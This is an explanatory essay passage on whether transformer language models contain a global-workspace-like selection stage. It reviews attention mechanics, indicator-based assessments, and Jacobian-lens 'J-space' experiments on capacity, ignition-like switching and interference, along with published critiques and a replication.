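All but one of these networks had a shared workspace, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. Ten slots were almost as bad as no workspace, which supports the claim that a limit can help. But two slots were worse than no workspace, and the best results came from room for several contents at once. The best size may depend on how many balls there are to follow. The poor result with ten slots is also odd, because that network could in principle use five and ignore the rest. This suggests that the network was harder to train, not that coordination is impossible with ten slots.

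In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) compared a full four-slot workspace with smaller ones and with none, using small simulated agents that had learned by imitation. Measures of how widely information was available collapsed when there was no workspace. The paper's introduction describes these measures as similar at every capacity above zero, but its abstract describes a graded decline with partial reductions. In both accounts, the collapse came from removing the workspace entirely, which removes the sharing as well as the capacity.

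Phua's agents filled their slots by a fixed rule. New information went into the first empty slot, or replaced the contents of a particular slot if all were full. The experiment therefore varied capacity without making information compete for slots by importance, and it didn't test a workspace larger than four slots. Broadcasting also made the agents fragile, because noise in the workspace spread through the agent. A chain has a similar weakness, because each step depends on the one before. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of ten steps is right only about 60% of the time.

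In 2026, Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues added the Global Key-Value Workspace to language models that were already trained. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes their method as working on the key-value cache, where a transformer stores information from earlier positions for its attention heads to use. The method selects some components of the cache, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all the components. This improved reasoning. Selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of a full broadcast and required less computation. This comparison comes close to separating the effect of the capacity limit from the effect of broadcasting, and the benefit of the limit was the reduced computation.

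Limiting the size of the workspace saves computation. If 1,000 modules all communicate in pairs, each cycle takes a million comparisons. If each module instead writes to and reads from eight slots, a cycle takes 16,000. The saving shrinks as the workspace grows, and with 500 slots the workspace also takes a million comparisons. This is a good engineering reason for a small workspace, but faster hardware would weaken it.

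### A workspace ten or a thousand times larger

If people can hold 1 to 4 unrelated items, a workspace ten times larger would hold 10 to 40, and one a thousand times larger would hold 1,000 to 4,000. What a system would lose with this extra capacity depends on how the limit helps with coordination.

One answer is that any bound will do as long as it forces a selection. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023) says that modules must compete because a workspace of fixed capacity can't admit them all at once. On this account, the workspace's size matters only relative to the number of candidates, so it could be very large if there were enough of them. A workspace with 1,000 places would exclude 90% of 10,000 candidates but none of 500.

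The bouncing-ball results count against this answer, at least as a general rule. Two slots force stricter selection than five, yet the network with two slots did far worse. A bound can also keep most contents out without making modules work on the same one. If the workspace broadcasts ten contents and two modules each respond to one at random, they will choose the same content 10% of the time. With 1,000 contents, they will do so 0.1% of the time.

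The other answer is that coordination needs shared content and an order of steps. Orchestra players each have hundreds of bars of music, and the conductor's beat keeps them in the same bar. Longer parts wouldn't make this harder. Similarly, a workspace could hold thousands of contents if something marked one as current and determined the next step. In the calculation at the start, the 7 could stay in the workspace with the 14 as long as the subtraction module worked on the 14.

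This answer fits the evidence better. Hearsay-II kept a large store and chose which module to run next, and He and Wu's models could chain two steps without excluding any module from the broadcast. It doesn't explain why ten slots were so much worse than eight in the bouncing-ball task, unless the network failed to learn which slots to use. A much larger workspace might have the same problem. If it held 1,000 contents instead of one, the system would have to learn reliable labels or an index for modules to identify what is current. For a system that often meets new situations, a small workspace may be the easier way to coordinate its modules.

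Unlike a small workspace, a larger one with good labels might be able to run several chains side by side, each with its own current content, as a computer runs several programs. The chains would have to wait for one another only when they needed the same module or when crosstalk mixed up their contents. People seem unable to do two unfamiliar calculations at once, but the need for coordination within each calculation doesn't explain this limit.

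## Where a transformer could make a single selection

Coherence, conflict and coordination each require a choice at some point, though a single part doesn't always make it for the whole system. The part that chooses is easy to identify in the Blums' Conscious Turing Machine, because its design includes a tournament with a stage at the end. The ordinary transformer wasn't designed with a stage, so to find out whether any of its parts does the same job, we need a test that doesn't depend on what the part looks like.

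A part of a system is a selection stage if it meets three conditions:

- **Passage:** every candidate content has to go through it, with no other route to the rest of the system.
- **Exclusion:** choosing one candidate keeps its rivals out, instead of letting them through in a weaker form.
- **Reach:** the result goes to the whole system.

Many bottlenecks meet only some of these conditions. A small lift carries one person at a time, but it fails the passage condition if the building also has stairs. Everyone who boards a flight goes through airport security, but letting one passenger through doesn't keep the next one out. At an auction, every bid goes to the auctioneer and only one wins, but the painting goes to only one buyer.

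*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) uses *uptake* for the process that determines which information enters a workspace. Passage and exclusion together describe a strict form of uptake, while reach describes broadcast.

Engineers can add a bottleneck to a transformer. *Associative Transformer* (2023) describes one that selects 64 tokens from a pool of about 2,000 in a task with triangles, and 256 from about 14,400 in relational reasoning tasks. This is a tight capacity limit, but dozens of tokens still get through together. The paper's comparison of several designs lists the standard Vision Transformer, which applies the usual architecture to images, as having no bottleneck.

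### The parts one at a time

An illustrative language model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer has $80 \times 64 = 5{,}120$ heads. Each head computes a separate set of attention weights at every position, so a forward pass over 1,000 tokens involves $5{,}120 \times 1{,}000 = 5.12$ million sets, or 64,000 per layer. The number of weights in a set grows from one at position 1 to 1,000 at position 1,000, for a total of 500,500 weights per head and about 2.56 billion in the model. The weights in each set sum to one, but nothing in the architecture makes the sets concentrate on the same tokens.

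| Part | What enters | What it selects | What bypasses it | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, at one position | Vectors from that position and earlier ones | Source positions, by weight | The position's existing vector and all other heads | All three, though a large lead in score comes close to exclusion |
| All heads in a layer, at one position | The same vectors | Nothing jointly | The position's existing vector | All three |
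| Feedforward block, at one position | That position's vector | Patterns to respond to | The existing vector and all other positions | Passage and reach; exclusion is possible but not built in |
| Residual stream, at one position | Everything the layers add there | Nothing | Contents at other positions | Exclusion and reach; passage holds only for that position |
| A whole layer, across positions | 1,000 vectors | Nothing jointly | All 1,000 vectors, which also continue unchanged | Passage and exclusion; reach extends only to later layers |

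A single head comes closest to a competition. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, explain how it works. The head turns the vector at each position into three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query at position $i$ by the key at position $j$ gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the scores determine the weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

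Raising one position's score lowers every other position's weight, so the positions compete. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. If the scores are five times larger, the first position gets 99.3%. A head can therefore take almost everything from one source, but the others always keep some weight, so it never quite meets the exclusion condition.

Butlin and colleagues nevertheless see nothing like ignition in this mechanism, because it weights its inputs by degrees. The formula supports this view. With two sources, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its lead in score. As the lead goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the weight rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. In the inhibition model, a similarly small change in input took the face population from silence to dominance. Larger scores make a head's response steeper, but it remains continuous.

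The more serious difficulty is that the weights determine only how much one head draws from each position. They don't select contents for the whole system. In "The river burst its", the vector at "river" may record that the word is a noun, that it is singular and that it refers to water. A weight of 0.8 on "river" doesn't determine which of these facts the head copies. That depends on how the head computes its values, which training has fixed. Another head can also put most of its weight on "burst", and the first head's weights don't prevent this. The word "attention" makes this easy to miss, but Butlin and colleagues consider the mechanism only loosely related to attention as neuroscientists understand it.

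The 64 heads in a layer don't select a single result among themselves. They all compute from the same incoming vectors, and no head receives another's result before the layer adds all the results to the stream. Each head also has its full attention weight to distribute, whatever the others do. If one head's output is evidence that "bank" means the side of a river and another's is evidence that it means a financial institution, the layer adds both. The outputs can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and training can even shape one head to cancel another reliably, because both respond to the same vectors. But the layer doesn't compare the strength of the two outputs before adding them.

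Engineers could make modules compete by applying the formula for attention weights to modules instead of positions. Butlin and colleagues describe such a design, which VanRullen and Kanai proposed in 2021 and Goyal and colleagues also used. The workspace's current state supplies the query, each module supplies a key, and one set of weights determines how much each module contributes. Increasing one module's weight therefore reduces the weights of all the others. The competition would still be soft, but there would be one for the whole system instead of 5.12 million.

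The feedforward block runs after the heads and uses the vector at a position once their results are in it, so it is the first part of the layer that can respond to a disagreement between heads. Each of its units responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own contribution. A unit that detects strong evidence for the riverbank could subtract the financial meaning, but nothing in the design requires it to. *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025) describes the output vector as the input embedding plus weighted sums of all the heads' messages and all the feedforward outputs. A losing meaning disappears from this sum only if a later term happens to cancel it. The block also works on one position at a time. Over 80 layers and 1,000 positions, the model runs 80,000 separate feedforward calculations, and those at "river" never receive the vector at "burst" directly.

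### The stream and the layer

The residual stream looks more promising, because everything the layers compute at a position has to go into it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel for components in different layers. The stream therefore meets the passage condition for a single position. Its fixed width is also a kind of capacity limit.

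The residual stream can be a bottleneck for a transformer's whole stack of layers without being one for any single layer's heads. Suppose the stream's vector has 8,192 numbers and each head computes 128 before the layer converts them to the vector's full width. The 64 heads in one layer produce $64 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ numbers, exactly as many as the stream can carry. The heads in all 80 layers produce 655,360, or 80 times as many.

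Even a real bottleneck of this sort wouldn't exclude any particular content, just as the limit on the household internet connection's total capacity still let both films through. A vector can hold several contents at once as different directions, and more of them than it has dimensions. Dehaene and Naccache, in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), observe that concepts can share dimensions without interfering as long as few are active at a time.

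The residual stream shows little sign of narrowing with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual numbers in the stream change continuously from layer to layer and that activity becomes denser in later layers. This is weak evidence about selection, because one content can involve many of the numbers, so a dense vector might express a single interpretation. Still, if the stream shut out most of its input, we would expect activity to become sparser at some layer.

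A head's output can also affect only part of the model's computation. If a head in layer 40 of 80 adds something to the stream at position 600 of 1,000, the 40 later layers can use it during that forward pass, but only at positions 600 to 1,000. That makes $40 \times 401 = 16{,}040$ of the 80,000 combinations of layer and position, or about a fifth, not counting the feedforward block in layer 40, which can also use it at position 600. Content written earlier can affect more of them, but only content present at the first position and the lowest layer could in principle affect them all.

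Looking at a whole layer avoids the problem of looking at one position in isolation, since for a 1,000-token text, 1,000 vectors go in and 1,000 come out. But a layer has the same problem as the heads on a larger scale, because it makes 1,000 additions, one at each position, and no operation compares the results and picks a winner. Its capacity also grows with the text. With 2,000 tokens there would be 2,000 vectors, whereas the workspace that Goyal and colleagues added to their transformers had eight slots however many positions wrote to it.

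The program does pick a single option when it samples the next token, but that happens after the last layer.

### What theorists have concluded

Butlin and colleagues assessed transformers against a different list, which they derived from global workspace theory. It has four indicators, each adding to the ones before:

1. The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. It has a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck in the flow of information and a selective attention mechanism.
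3. Information in the workspace is available to all modules.
4. Attention depends on the system's current state, so that it can use the workspace to query modules in succession during a complex task.

They offer the list as evidence about consciousness, but each item describes a function, so the list can also be used to assess access alone. They define a bottleneck as a workspace that holds less than the modules feeding into it can hold together. This is looser than the exclusion condition, because a workspace with room for 100 of 1,000 candidates would qualify even if some of the 100 contradicted one another. For broadcast, they require that even the modules that process the system's input receive what is in the workspace, so information has to flow back to them.

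They then consider the best case for calling a transformer's residual stream a workspace, with the heads and feedforward blocks as the modules. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it, which would make it a bottleneck. Later heads can use its contents at any position, which would count as broadcast. What a layer adds depends on what earlier layers have added, which would make attention depend on the system's state.

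Their first objection is that the stream has the same number of dimensions as the input to the system, so it may not be a bottleneck. This doesn't seem decisive, because their own definition compares the workspace with the modules, not the input. By that definition, whether the stream is a bottleneck depends on whether one counts the modules in a single layer or in the whole model.

They consider an objection about broadcast more fundamental. If each module belongs to one layer, a module in layer 20 never receives what layer 40 writes, so there is no global broadcast. If modules extend over many layers, they include the parts of the residual stream that were supposed to be the workspace, so they have no separate workspace to share. Butlin and colleagues conclude that there is "only a relatively weak case" that transformer-based language models have any of the four properties.

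The dilemma is a good reason to deny that the parts form a classic workspace, in which modules both send and receive, but it is a weaker objection to a selection stage. A content chosen in layer 20 could still reach all of the remaining 60 layers, even though the parts that proposed it get nothing back. That might be enough to settle a conflict over the next word, but it would not support a repeated cycle in which a module receives the winner and makes a new proposal.

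Perceiver, another architecture in the same assessment, has the narrow channel that a transformer seems to lack, but does not send the channel's contents to every module. It has a single space of limited capacity, which takes in selected information from its inputs and updates its state as more arrives. Other researchers had argued that it implements a working global workspace. Butlin and colleagues find it closer to one than a transformer is, and accept that it arguably has modules, a bottleneck and attention that depends on its state. But the input modules generally receive nothing back, and although one version has several output modules, a query specifies which of them will act on a given trial.

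Butlin, Long and colleagues returned to the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026). According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), the article sets out the method more formally and argues that it can accommodate theories that don't reduce consciousness to computation. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* raises a general difficulty with the approach, which is that researchers can check an indicator's predictions only in cases where they also know the outcome. This is a serious problem if the outcome is consciousness, but it doesn't arise for a bottleneck, because researchers can look for one directly.

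Chandaria and colleagues begin their own examination of transformers with a similar objection. They argue that attention computes the relevance of every token in parallel, so representations don't compete for a limited-capacity resource and there is "no bottleneck forcing selection". They add that attention doesn't shift or evolve over time. This is right for a single layer but seems too strong for 80 layers, because a head in layer 50 computes its scores from vectors that the first 49 layers have changed, so its weights can depend on the outputs of earlier heads.

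They also qualify the objection, writing that a system's functional organisation "cannot simply be read off its feedforward form". They regard the evidence for the J-space as only a partial answer to the worry about competition, because it concerns a single forward pass and doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories require.

### What training can add to the parts

The analysis so far has a large gap because it covers only what a transformer's parts can do with any weights, including the random ones a model starts with. A trained model's behavior depends on the weights it has learned. Training could lead a model to route every important decision through a single selection, even though the architecture doesn't require it.

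Exclusion is the easiest of the three conditions to learn. Suppose the vector at "bank" contains the riverbank meaning at a strength of 1.05 and the financial meaning at 1.00. Suppose also that the feedforward block in each layer adds a quarter of the gap between them to the stronger meaning and subtracts the same amount from the weaker. The gap then grows by half in every layer. After nine layers the strengths are 1.99 and 0.06, and a tenth layer removes the weaker meaning. This is much the same process as mutual inhibition between the face and house populations, with layers in place of moments in time. The ten layers would take up an eighth of the illustrative model's depth.

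The absence of loops doesn't rule out such a process. Butlin and colleagues point out, in discussing a rival theory, that a feedforward network with enough layers can reproduce any finite sequence of operations by a network with feedback. The usual way is to repeat the same weights in successive layers. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so training would have to produce a suitable rule ten times, but the architecture allows that.

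A wide vector can still have a small capacity. Butlin and colleagues suggest two ways to limit what a workspace can hold: giving it few dimensions, or giving it **attractors**, which are states that nearby states move towards and then stay in. If the layers pull every starting vector towards one of two such states, the resulting vector can represent only two different contents, even if it has 8,192 numbers.

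Training could also create something like broadcast. Each head responds to only some directions in the residual stream. In a model with random weights, no small set of directions is especially important. But suppose that after training, 3,000 of the 5,120 heads respond to one small set of directions, while only 20 respond to any given direction outside it. Content in the shared set would then influence far more of the later computation than the same content elsewhere, and the components that write to those directions would determine which contents have this influence.

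In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache argue that language models develop a separation between modules and a workspace because they believe it is useful for flexible planning. The initial architecture has no such separation, and training doesn't explicitly promote one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a related reason to expect it, which is that a common format lets a network write an intermediate result once and use it in many later processes. The paper also accepts that some features of global workspace theory, including separate input processors and broadcast through recurrent loops, have "no clean analog" in a transformer. In another commentary from the same collection, Butlin, Long and two colleagues call the research highly significant but remain uncertain about parts of the case for a functional workspace.

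This counter-argument shows that we can't infer from a transformer's components alone that it is unable to select. It doesn't show that a transformer does select, and a learned selection would be weaker than a built-in one in at least one respect. In the Blums' machine, a content that loses the tournament has no other way to reach the stage, whereas in a transformer, a content that fails to enter the shared directions can remain elsewhere in the vector, where any later head with suitable weights can still use it. Passing through the shared directions would therefore be a learned tendency that some inputs might override. Even when the layers settle on the riverbank meaning at one position, any of the other 999 positions could still favour the financial meaning in its own vector.

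## What measurements show at a single position

Only measurements can show whether training has given a transformer this kind of learned selection. The most detailed ones are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for contents that the model is disposed to put into words. They then examined how many of these contents the vector at one position can hold, how suddenly one takes over, and whether two interfere with each other.

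### Reading words from a vector

The method starts from a small change, such as nudging the vector at "river" slightly in one direction, halfway through the model's layers. The effect passes through the remaining layers and on to later positions, where it makes some words more likely and others less. In a single text, this could be an accident of the wording. For example, a direction might raise the score of "spider" by 10 in one text out of a hundred and do nothing in the others. It would look powerful to someone who tested only that text, but its average effect over all hundred is 0.1, half that of a direction that adds 0.2 every time.

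Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the effect over about 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each layer $\ell$, this gives a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the top of the model, at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets, called a Jacobian, describes how a tiny change to each number in the lower vector affects each number in the upper one. Combining the average with the model's usual step from final vector to word scores produces one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The method's name is the **Jacobian lens**.

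The vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has numbers, so a mixture of enough word-directions can reproduce any vector. The J-space is useful only because it is limited to vectors that combine a few word-directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. To find the J-space contents at a position, the researchers search for the few directions that best reconstruct the vector there.

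To check that the model uses these contents, they gave it sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

They also built representations of such unspoken ideas without the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the idea's J-space contents at their original values. Most of the remainder's influence in this kind of reasoning therefore seems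 to have come through the J-space, a result that comes close to meeting the passage condition.

Routine processing, however, can bypass the J-space. The model read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so information about the language must also have reached the output by a route the swap didn't affect. Workspace theorists would expect this of routine work.

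The lens gives almost no readable output in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers its output is mostly the next word. Gurnee and colleagues treat the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth as the workspace.

### How many contents fit

Adding another word-direction usually improves the reconstruction of a vector a little, so a count of active contents needs a stopping point. Gurnee and colleagues stopped counting when another word-direction helped less than random directions did. By this measure, the J-space is nearly empty in the early layers and typically holds about 25 active directions in the middle layers.

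Those directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, after subtracting what random directions would explain. This small share doesn't by itself show that the directions can hold only a few ideas, but it does show that most of what the model represents lies elsewhere. The researchers also used a tool that breaks the activity into a large set of learned features. After they set aside features that directly produce the next word, at most about 15% of the features lined up with the J-space. Much of the rest was bookkeeping, such as a feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

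Twenty-five active directions may represent far fewer than 25 separate contents. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Dehaene and Naccache suggest that many of the directions are facets of one object or scene, and that the J-space might best be understood as holding a single state of mind.

The count can also be too low. In their commentary for Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI systems, Butlin, Long and two colleagues note that the lens can only find contents that have a token. "Sheepdog" may have no direction, while "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have one each. The method could therefore count one idea three times and miss another, so 25 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of ideas.

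Lists of words give a better idea of how many unrelated contents fit at one position. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at every comma which of the words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma, and this number stayed the same as the list went on and older words dropped out. At any single layer, only one or two were present.

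Related words behaved very differently. A few words into a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present, including those the model hadn't reached yet. The model can't have stored those from the list, so the J-space seems to represent a category through the words that belong to it. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each with its own category, a category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. In one example, a single colour after eight animals was enough for colour words to replace the animal words. Words had lasted for many positions within a block, so it was the new topic, not the passage of time, that removed them.

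Ranking words exaggerates this kind of competition. A top 25 has room for only 25 words, so if colour words move into it, animal words are pushed out, even if their own directions are as active as before. The count of related words can reach nearly 80 only because it combines 14 layers, which have 350 places in total. The cut-off is a less likely explanation for the low count of unrelated words, since one or two words take up only a small part of a layer's 25 places. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the main patterns hold with other cut-offs.

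A bigger uncertainty is whether the task required the model to keep the words active at all. As the experiment is described, the model only had to read the lists, and attention heads can retrieve an earlier word from that word's position whenever it is needed. The limit of six may therefore reflect how many words were useful to the model, not the most it could keep active.

If the limit is real, it matters mainly for coordination. A component that reads the J-space at a particular layer would find one topic, or one or two unrelated words, so it could easily identify what is current. Keeping one coherent interpretation wouldn't require dropping "shark" or "violin", since they don't contradict each other. One or two unrelated words is close to the one to four unrelated items that people can hold, but if all the middle layers count as a single moment, the model's figure rises to six and the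 match is weaker.

### Two countries in one word

To test whether a content takes over gradually or all at once, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that doesn't exist. Each token enters a transformer as a fixed vector, its **embedding**. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

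so that an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives 30% of country A and 70% of country B. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 each time.

Let $h_\alpha$ be the vector that the blend produces at some layer. The researchers measured how far it had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}.$$

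If a layer passed on the blend unchanged, $s$ would equal $\alpha$, so raising the share from 10% to 90% would mean raising $\alpha$ by 0.8.

The early layers came fairly close to this. But from about 38% of the model's depth, the vector stayed near one country until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. The transition narrowed over several layers, fastest between about 21% and 42% of the depth.

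This is the result most relevant to coherence. Someone's sister can want to visit both France and China, but a single word can't name both. The model settled on one country in its middle layers, although it could have carried 55% of one and 45% of the other through to the final layers and divided its predictions between them.

It is less clear that the switch marks entry to a workspace. The measurement above used the whole vector, and most of the vector's activity lies outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-space part and the remainder separately, both switched. The J-space part switched slightly more sharply, and its switch became sharp in earlier layers. Halfway up the model, the J-space part of the most ambiguous blends was close to one country or the other in most sentences, while the remainder was still often in between. A little higher up, both had settled on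 one country.

This order could mean that the J-space settles first and the rest of the vector follows. It could also mean that the same process runs throughout the vector and finishes slightly sooner along directions chosen for their connection to particular words.

A deep network can produce a sharp switch without any workspace. If each layer makes the response 30% steeper at its midpoint, ten layers make it almost 14 times as steep. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who moved gradually from one input to another and found that representations in the middle layers hardly change within stable regions but jump at the boundaries between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a parallel to ignition. It could equally be a reason to doubt that the J-space is special here, because if the whole representation jumps, its J-space part will jump too. An experiment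 could separate the two explanations by holding the J-space part at "France" while the blend moves towards China. If the rest of the representation still jumped, the switch wouldn't depend on the J-space.

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, considers the result close to trivial. He reads "ignition" as just the point where the model commits to an interpretation, which an ambiguous input was bound to reveal. Calling this inevitable seems too strong, since the early layers respond smoothly to the same inputs. But Hoel is right that a system can commit to an interpretation without having a workspace.

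Gurnee and colleagues also found that the responses to the most ambiguous blends fell into two clusters, one near each country. In people, the same faint sound can likewise produce two kinds of brain response. But a forward pass has no random step, so the same blend in the same sentence always gives the same result, and the clusters must come from differences between sentences or countries. If the threshold lay anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the sentence, and the switch took a change of 0.02 in $\alpha$, only about 10% of sentences would be partway through the switch at an $\alpha$ of 0.5. A steep response with a varying threshold is therefore enough to produce two clusters, and the clusters add little to the evidence for steepness.

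The experiment also always has two contents competing. As the model of mutually inhibiting populations showed, competition can produce an abrupt switch even in a system that a single content would enter gradually. Dehaene and Naccache propose a more suitable test of ignition, in which a model that accepts images receives one picture at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should stay inactive up to a threshold and switch on above it. After seeing the results for blended countries, they accepted that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, but they didn't withdraw their reservation about ignition.

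### Two tasks at once

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether one content makes it harder for another to enter the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having the model copy a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things. These were citrus fruits and either farm animals or the value of $3^2 - 2$. They looked at the lens's top ten words at each copied token. Wherever one task's content appeared, they checked whether the other's did too, and compared the result with prompts that gave each task alone.

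| Held together | Both present at the same token | Expected from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as they would have by chance. The concept and the calculation mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, citrus words appeared at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", and the result of the calculation appeared at "on". Doing both tasks together also caused interference, mostly with the calculation. Its result reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the model had only the calculation to do, and in 72% when it also had to hold a concept.

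Crosstalk might explain this separation, if a calculation uses the same directions in the J-space that a held concept would occupy. Coordination might also explain it, because a chain of steps can go wrong if a component picks up the wrong content between steps. Two other explanations fit less well: a shortage of places in the top ten, because fruit and animals fitted into the same ten, and contradiction, because an orange is compatible with the number seven. Researchers could test whether the steps or the numbers cause the separation by replacing the calculation with a single number to keep in mind.

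People delay the second of two quick responses, but the model can move one task to a neighbouring token and still do both within the sentence. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate and say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace. The experiment also measured whether the result appeared in the J-space, but didn't require the model to give an answer.

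Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more informative about conflicts between responses. They gave the model sentences that hint at something without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower that tourists climb. They then told it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe. The second instruction creates a conflict because the sentence strongly suggests France. Removing the direction for the implied concept between 38% and 54% of the model's depth had little effect when the model was told to name the concept. But when it was told to avoid the concept, it produced it about five times as often as before. Removing the direction for a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Between 75% and 92% of the depth, removing the implied concept's direction made the model less likely to say the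 concept under either instruction.

The J-space seems to help override a strong response here, as the simulated workspace did in the Stroop task. Yet the model needed France in the J-space to avoid saying "France". If the J-space had excluded the response the model had to override, the model would have handled the conflict worse. The model appears to settle the conflict after both sides have gained access, like a person who feels the urge to drop a hot plate but carries it to the table anyway.

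### Whether the method assumes its result

Hoel's main objection is to the lens. Gurnee and colleagues identify contents by their influence on later words, then present a model's ability to report those contents as evidence of a workspace. Hoel argues that a theory of consciousness built only on reportability can't fail, because its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source.

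This is a strong objection to treating the J-space as a test for consciousness, but a weaker one to the measurements of access. The definition guarantees some connection between J-space contents and later words, but not that unrelated words displace one another or that a calculation and a concept don't occur at the same token. Hoel also notes that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool that applies the model's final step directly to the vector at an earlier layer, recovers much of the same structure. Hoel takes this as a sign that the J-space is little more than reportability, but the overlap also makes the structure less likely to be an artefact of averaging Jacobians.

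The upper boundary of the workspace is more open to question. Gurnee and colleagues leave out the last few layers because the lens mostly shows the next word there. They admit that this choice was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled way to tell next-word representations from workspace ones. The choice of layers affects the count of six unrelated words, but not the count of one or two at a single layer.

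Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence for the boundaries that doesn't come from the readouts. For every pair of layers, they compared how the word-directions are arranged relative to one another. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers formed three blocks, a long one in the middle with a shorter one on either side. Hoel considers this one of the few findings that the method doesn't build in, because the lens calculates the directions separately for each layer. But Hoel also presents someone else's analysis of several open models, which shows no sharp division into three, and describes it as early work and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues say that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that looking at only a sample of layers makes it look sharper than it is. A gradual transition would make it harder to describe the workspace as a distinct stage, but the model could still have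 a limit on how much it holds.

### Other models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated part of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over 25 texts instead of 1,000, which Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons suggest is enough. Swapping contents had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments with other languages and misspelled words worked, but those with planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable. When the team compared layers, the middle of the model seemed to contain two or three overlapping bands.

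The results for two-step questions were harder to interpret. In Qwen, exchanging the final answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate idea. Exchanging "France" for "China" may work partly because the direction for "France" resembles the one for "Paris". If so, the exchange changes the answer directly and provides little evidence about a hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on closely related pairs of this kind. In Sonnet 4.5, however, exchanging the intermediate idea took effect in clearly earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which is hard to explain by resemblance alone.

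Nanda considers the evidence overwhelming that models keep intermediate results in shared directions. He is less convinced by the details of the J-space's structure, some of which he thinks could have other explanations or might not hold in other models. His replication doesn't settle those doubts, because the experiments he lists don't include the count of active directions, the word lists, the blended countries or the two simultaneous tasks. He also thinks that if only one circuit writes a piece of content and only one other circuit reads it, that content might not use a shared direction. It would then bypass the J-space even if it mattered to the answer.

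*Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a November 2026 study, extends the lens to models that process images as well as text. The study applies the lens to the part of the model that analyses the image and the part that combines the image with a question. An image can take up far more positions than the question, so a plain average over positions would mostly reflect the image. The researchers therefore give image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the lens for the second part.

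They found that the question changes which concepts are accessible in the model. For example, a question about the object in a photograph requires different information from a question about its colour. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in text. They gave their model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to predict that word, the model produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when the task was to name the part of speech.

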